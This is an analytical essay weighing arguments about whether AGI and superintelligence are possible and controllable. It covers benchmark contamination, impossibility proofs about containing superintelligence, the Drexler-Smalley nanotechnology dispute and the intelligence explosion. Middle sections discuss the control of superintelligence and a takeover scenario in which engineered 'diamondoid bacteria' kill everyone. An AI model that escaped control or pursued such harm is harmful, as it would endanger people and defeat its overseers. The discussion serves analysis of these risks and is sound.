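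It isn't clear what the model must be a model of. Engineers would need to know a great deal about brains to simulate one, but perhaps not to build something that does the same work. The Wright brothers built an airplane without a mathematical model of a bird. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and parents produce new intelligent beings without understanding how a brain works. People who train a neural network choose its general structure and a learning rule, and training determines the rest.

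Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained network is still an implicit model, and that it fails because its examples come from a non-ergodic process. This reply again relies on the lack of a guarantee. The argument fails at the fourth premise, because they have not ruled out machines that handle new situations imperfectly but as well as people do. Smith has also said that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The claim that human-level AI will never exist is therefore partly a forecast about mathematics, and Popper thought nobody could make that kind of forecast scientifically.

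Some defenders of AGI appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*. It shows that a neural network with a single layer between its input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as we like, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, that real situations have no fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to match. Their first reply is correct, so the theorem does not establish that AGI is achievable. Their third is weaker. People's answers change with their experiences, but a fixed rule can produce changing answers if it takes the whole history as its input. A language model does this when it applies the same stored numbers to an entire conversation.

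Another defence starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. A brain is a finite physical system. If we treat it as isolated, quantum mechanics describes how its state changes over a time t by

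U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H represents the energy of all its particles and their interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature. A quantum computer could therefore simulate a brain in principle.

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, applying it would require knowing H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. Third, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

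The second reply is a good reason to think that nobody will copy a particular brain atom by atom. But the final reply doesn't count against AGI. A person's life is also only one course of events, and people are intelligent without being able to fully predict their environment. An exact simulation that behaved as one person would, in surroundings it could interact with, would be as intelligent as that person.

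### The benchmark evidence

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real faults in software. Leading systems scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data.

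Memorised solutions inflate a system's score, but many of the flawed tests lower it by rejecting correct answers.

Their other criticisms are also reasonable. When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Developers who aim for a high score can raise it without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

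Landgrebe and Smith then compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit memorisation, on which leading models scored roughly 23 per cent when it appeared in 2025. That figure was out of date well before their paper appeared. By February 2026, OpenAI had reported about 57 per cent for its GPT-5.3-Codex model on the public part of the test. OpenAI measured this itself, and solutions to public problems can leak, but a score that more than doubles within months is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

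Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests whose material is constantly renewed will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.) The International Mathematical Olympiad is such a test, because its problems are new each year. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Their proofs were new sequences, so the prediction is false as worded. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and Smith has said that machines can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings". But a version of the prediction limited to open-ended work, such as managing an office or looking after a patient, would be harder to test.

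Landgrebe and Smith say it would be a mistake to treat the failings of benchmarks as proof of their thesis. A faulty test can't show whether an ability is present.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is made of ordinary atoms. If its physical activity is what makes a person intelligent, then the laws of nature allow matter to be intelligent, and any argument that they don't must contain an error. Any argument that heavier-than-air flight is impossible must likewise contain an error, because sparrows fly. Someone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical can deny that the brain's physical activity is enough for intelligence, but Landgrebe and Smith can't, because they are materialists.

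We need a further theory to infer from human brains that computers could have human-level intelligence, just as we needed a theory of lift to infer from sparrows that aircraft could fly. One candidate is that a computer can simulate any physical process. Another is that intelligence depends on how neurons process signals, not on what they are made of. The second theory has gained support as artificial networks have learned to recognise faces and hold conversations, which only brains could do before. Neither theory is certain. If Penrose were right that the brain relies on physics that computers can't simulate, brains would still show that machines using the same physics could have human-level intelligence, but not that digital computers could.

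The brain's existence also doesn't show that people can find out how to build such a machine. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists and deny only that anyone could find it by learning from examples. Pointing to a brain therefore doesn't answer their argument, though Guerzhoy's objection does.

Evolution, which has no foresight, produced intelligence within about 600 million years of the first nervous systems. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that we can't infer from this that intelligence is fairly easy to find, because anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens. They noted that arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival have the same flaw.

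The brain also gives us little evidence about how much power AGI would need or when it might arrive. The brain runs on 20 watts, but an artificial system might need a million times as much, or take centuries to develop. The brain also existed in 1957, when Simon was making his forecasts, so its existence alone cannot show that AGI is near.

Finally, a human brain is not an example of *superintelligence*, a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The brain's size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas transistors can switch billions of times. These limits make it plausible that something could be more intelligent than a person, but they don't show how much more.

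### Claims that nobody could control a superintelligence

Some researchers argue that if people did build a superintelligence, nobody could control it. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues put forward a mathematical version in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They used Turing's proof from 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. Their argument has four steps:

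1. Suppose an inspection program could examine any other program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. The inspection program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such inspection program exists.

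The proof is correct, but it concerns an inspector that gives the right answer for *every* program. To contain one superintelligence, people need the right answer only for that program. By the same reasoning, no inspector can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 7, but a program that only prints the number 3 clearly never will. The argument contains the same mistake that Guerzhoy found in the proof about learning, and fails at the third premise.

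Engineers can also use an inspector that sometimes answers "don't know", and run only the programs it has shown to be safe. Such an inspector rejects many harmless programs but need not approve a harmful one. Software developers already use tools like this to prevent certain kinds of error. But nobody knows how to prove that a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers is safe, or even how to define "harm" precisely enough to try. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't show that such a proof is impossible.

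Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies similar mathematics to AGI itself. He proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it has AGI, and that a system can lose its generality when the mix of tasks changes slightly. But he does not deny that systems can become more and more capable. He rules out a standard of generality that people don't meet either, since they also do well on some mixes of tasks and badly on others, and nobody can certify a person's intelligence by inspecting their brain.

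Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that superintelligence is uncontrollable. What he means by this depends on the kind of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself where the passenger should go.

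One of his proofs about explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This shows that no machine can obey every possible order, but a human assistant couldn't obey that one either. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions". They class "uncontainability" as proved, but their general conclusion is that logical results of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that control will fail.

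Yampolskiy also compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their reconstruction, he argues that a superintelligence would keep learning and changing its own code, so permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Checking the code can't give complete certainty, especially when a system can store parts of it elsewhere, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no chance to try again.

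The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading. Conservation of energy limits what any machine can produce, but no known law implies that every control system must eventually fail. The argument therefore rests on the record of ordinary software, a regularity without known exceptions, like the apparent inertness of the noble gases before 1962. It also assumes that every bug could be fatal. Aircraft software contains bugs, but engineers limit the damage with backup systems and with pilots who can take over. It is reasonable to doubt that similar safeguards would work against a machine cleverer than its operators, but that doubt does not prove they would fail.

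A more careful version of the argument uses probability. If the chance of losing control stays at 1 per cent every year, control will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and people learn enough to reduce it by a tenth each year, the total chance of ever losing control is only about 9.5 per cent, however long the machine runs. To show that permanent control is impossible, Yampolskiy would have to show that the risk cannot fall fast enough.

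Most people would still find a 9.5 per cent chance of killing everyone far too high to accept. Ord and colleagues' illustrative limit for the Large Hadron Collider was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than 600,000 times smaller. Someone who wants to build a superintelligence therefore has to do much more than refute the claim that control is impossible.

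## How have disputes over the powers of advanced AI been conducted?

Most public disputes about advanced AI don't involve a theorem. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions, and the reasons given for them, from Fridman's podcast. On whether AI could cause human extinction, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory. The speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. About three quarters of all the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise.

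Critics of the warnings about extinction have mostly argued in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Journal reviewers might have asked for those premises. Several of the best-known exchanges were in writing, though, so we can check what each side claimed.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

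People who warn about superintelligence often say it could invent tiny machines that build things atom by atom. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described "diamondoid bacteria" that would reproduce using sunlight and air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. The underlying idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who in *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined *molecular assemblers*, devices that would build objects, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions.

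Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, rejected assemblers in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). Finney's mailing-list post *Re: SciAm* (2001) quotes his argument at length:

1. The bond between two atoms depends on the exact position of every other atom nearby.
2. To put one atom in place, a robot must therefore control all the atoms around it, using a separate arm for each.
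3. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. The robot's fingers also consist of atoms, so they won't all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.
4. Atoms would stick to the fingers, so the robot often couldn't release them in the right place. This was the "sticky fingers" problem.

He concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this size were "simply not possible in our world".

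The size of atoms is a limit that no designer can avoid, so Smalley's argument would be strong if its second step were true. Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) published with three further letters between the two men. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and don't need holding separately. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers. A ribosome, for example, joins amino acids in a fixed order to make a protein. Smalley's argument therefore failed at its second step, because he had misdescribed the machine.

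Smalley then asked, in effect, what the existence of ribosomes proves possible. He said that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they could never make a silicon crystal or steel. It was a good question, but he was wrong about water. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that an enzyme from the pancreas works in almost dry organic solvents. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water.

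Drexler described a tiny factory that used conveyors and computer-controlled arms instead of enzymes. It would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably this way. This was his best objection, because chemists could test it one reaction at a time.

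Drexler and his supporters also treated the lack of a good objection as support. He wrote that Smalley's attack on a straw man might lead an observer to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism. The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. Even if that was true, assemblers remained what Betz would call a merely articulated possibility.

Smalley and Drexler also each warned that believing the other would do harm. Smalley said that Drexler had "scared our children", and Drexler said that failing to develop the technology would be like disarming unilaterally. Neither point bears on whether assemblers can exist. Some critics of AI warnings make the same kind of argument when they say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

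### Chemistry or engineering

Smalley called the central problem "primarily chemistry", while Drexler said that Smalley's questions went beyond chemistry to "systems engineering". Each assigned the question to his own field, but settling it required both. Chemists know best whether two molecules will react as intended at a particular spot, while engineers know more about how a factory can transport parts and tolerate errors. A chemist could reasonably have said that the factory would fail if there were too few reliable reactions, and an engineer that it might work if there were enough.

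A committee of the US National Research Council took this more cautious approach in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas lacked laboratory demonstrations. It did not claim that assemblers were impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the factories he proposed. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

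### Diamond-like machines and the experiments of 2026

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, reviewed what had happened since. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had led an attempt to develop Drexler's idea using diamond. One proposed tool would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. But pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off too, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. In one simulation the best version failed four times out of five, although a later paper reported that it worked every time. The only experimental group on the project, led by Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few blurred images of its surface, and switched to silicon.

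The essay called the research "fairly dead" and offered a guess that at the current pace such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. But it said that a new technique might revive the research, and that it is very hard to prove a technology won't work unless it breaks the laws of physics.

New evidence appeared within three years. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, 2026) describes experiments at a Canadian company. The researchers used a molecule that stands upright on a silicon surface and holds a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on a second, hydrogen-covered silicon surface above it, lowered that spot onto the molecule and pulled it away again. The carbon pair ended up where they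 wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They also placed nine pairs in an X shape and added pairs on top of existing ones to make four-atom chains.

In the company's second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, without preparing a spot for the carbon. The molecule left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, and shortened the molecule's legs. The modified molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

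Smalley was right that neighbouring atoms affect the result and that atoms can stick to the wrong thing, but wrong that controlling them would take more fingers. Drexler had said that if a reaction went wrong, one could change the molecules, their positions or the groups next to them, and these researchers did that. They worked in a vacuum at about −269°C, without water or enzymes.

The experiments support part of Drexler's chemistry but provide very little evidence about his factory. One company did them, on silicon rather than diamond, and each molecule delivers only one carbon pair before the researchers have to move to another molecule. With a 93 per cent success rate per step, the chance of nine correct placements in a row is about 52 per cent, and the chance of a hundred is less than 0.1 per cent. Building a machine with a billion atoms would require a far lower error rate or a good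 way to correct mistakes.

In the discussion below the 2023 essay, a commenter objected that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could develop such machines within a few years, not whether human researchers would. The commenter and the essayist turned out to agree more than it had seemed. Both thought it at least about 95 per cent likely that some material would allow a self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria. They disagreed mainly about how much the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence. The commenter guessed about 50 per cent for some kind of powerful nanofactory, but admitted making the number up.

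### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again. He called the result an *intelligence explosion*. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against it in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017):

1. Intelligence is always the ability to solve particular kinds of problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.
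2. A brain can achieve only what its surroundings allow. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things.
3. Science already uses its own results to improve itself. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but progress has been roughly linear because each discovery is harder than the last.
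4. Self-improving AI would face similar obstacles, so it would also progress at a roughly linear rate.

The title of Chollet's essay calls an intelligence explosion only implausible, but he concludes that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". His evidence about science supports a prediction that they will not achieve it much better than it supports the claim that they cannot.

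Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He objected that the theorem averages over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world is orderly. Guerzhoy later made much the same objection to the proof about learning human behaviour. Yudkowsky also pointed out that human brains can do many things that chimpanzee brains can't, including things our ancestors never had to do, so surroundings are not the only limit on intelligence. He added that human brains have hardly changed during the history of science, so that history can't show what would happen if researchers kept getting more intelligent.

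These replies show that Chollet had not ruled out an intelligence explosion, but they don't show that one will happen. That depends on whether improvements to AI speed up research faster than further improvements get harder.

In a simple model, AI does all the research on AI and works twice as fast each time its ability doubles. If its ability doubles r times whenever the total amount of research done doubles, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

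| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1/2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the top row, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as a chip shortage, slows it. Chollet's view implies that r is below 1, and Yudkowsky's that it could be well above 1. Estimates of r from past software progress fall on both sides of 1.

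It is also hard to say whether progress has been linear, because the answer depends on the units. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

By 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was doing some AI research work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

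Other evidence shows the kind of bottleneck Chollet described. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In software generally, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September.

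In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of an article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* They may both be right. AI can take over more of the research while overall progress stays steady, if the remaining work gets harder or depends on people. An index of AI capabilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without clearly accelerating. This is some evidence that an explosion was not already under way, but the index doesn't measure what r would be if AI did all the research.

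### Surveys of experts

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He was replying to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn on earlier surveys that Etzioni considered unrepresentative. Etzioni had asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when we would achieve superintelligence, and 80 had answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni added the last two figures and reported that for 92.5 per cent, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

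Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger.

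Etzioni's total also combined respondents who thought superintelligence would take more than 25 years with those who thought it would never happen. But 75 per cent of the same respondents expected superintelligence eventually. Both totals are correct, but only Etzioni's supports his title, and only if we assume that a distant danger doesn't count as a danger.

Small differences in a question can change the answers greatly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

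In a survey for an AAAI panel's report on the future of AI research (2025), 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This answer concerns only one route to AGI, so someone could give it and still expect AGI within ten years by a new method. But the website Futurism reported the result under the headline "Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End", although the companies were also paying for research into new methods.

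The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Developers have made large advances by training language models to reason through problems step by step. Some respondents may see that as scaling up a current approach, and others as a new approach. If such a system became an AGI, people could argue over whether the 76 per cent had been wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI more clearly, as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

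These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. Half of the remaining 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, not 50. The figure is approximate because medians from two questions don't combine exactly. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore makes it sound nearer than the experts said, and reporting the 20 per cent as "never" makes it sound more remote than they said.

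Even a well-worded survey measures opinion, and the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Surveys can show that an idea is not a fringe view, but a count of experts who say "never" doesn't establish an exclusion argument, which would require knowing their reasons.

### Rutherford and Szilard as an analogy

Russell often responds to claims that AGI is impossible or very distant by telling the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. In his version, less than a day separated the two. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he concludes that we shouldn't bet against human ingenuity when our future is at stake.

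The story supports that warning because it shows that a leading expert's dismissal can become obsolete quickly. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and the delay depends on whether we count to Szilard's idea, which came within weeks, or to the first reactor, which came nine years later.

Someone who expects slow progress can point to fusion power. Physicists have worked on it since the 1950s, and people have joked for decades that it is always 20 years away. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* compares molecular manufacturing to fusion. Drexler instead compared his work to studies of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The National Research Council likened Drexler's work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers later built, and to designs for space elevators, which nobody has built.

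Stories of sudden success or endless delay in the history of technology are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. That history is long enough that anyone who looks for either kind of story will probably find one, whether AGI is near or far. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1, and hearing the story should hardly change our opinion.

An analogy is more useful if it identifies something to measure. A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each reaction causes more than one further reaction on average, and an intelligence explosion depends similarly on the number r. Physicists had the measurements for uranium within months of discovering fission, but nobody has measured r well enough to settle the dispute.

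### Recurring faults

People on both sides of these disputes have changed the claim under dispute when someone criticised it. After the 2023 essay objected to "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky replied that he had "mostly shifted to trying to talk about 'covalently bonded' bacteria". Ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, so the new name doesn't distinguish the imagined machines from living cells, and a critic can't tell what to test. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar problem in the wider debate, where both critics and supporters of the warnings use terms such as "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably.

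Smalley shifted the burden of proof in his last letter to Drexler by writing that "your failure to provide a working strategy indicates that you implicitly concur". The lack of a design shows at most that nobody yet knows how to build an assembler. In his first letter, Drexler had quoted Smalley's earlier remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) dates the remark to October 2000, less than a year before Smalley's article. The quotation was embarrassing, but a general rule about scientists doesn't show that assemblers are possible.

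Smalley also confused timing with feasibility in his 2001 article. He asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and replied, "The simple answer is never." Evidence that nobody was close to building them could have supported "not soon", but to justify "never" he needed the argument about fingers, which failed. Supporters have made the reverse mistake by treating something they believed possible as if it were close. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

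In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." News organisations around the world repeated the warning, largely because it came from Hawking. He was an authority on black holes and the early universe, which have no bearing on how an AI would behave or whether people could control it. He may still have been right, but listeners had better reason to consult Stuart Russell, who had spent decades working on AI, and to ask him for his argument.
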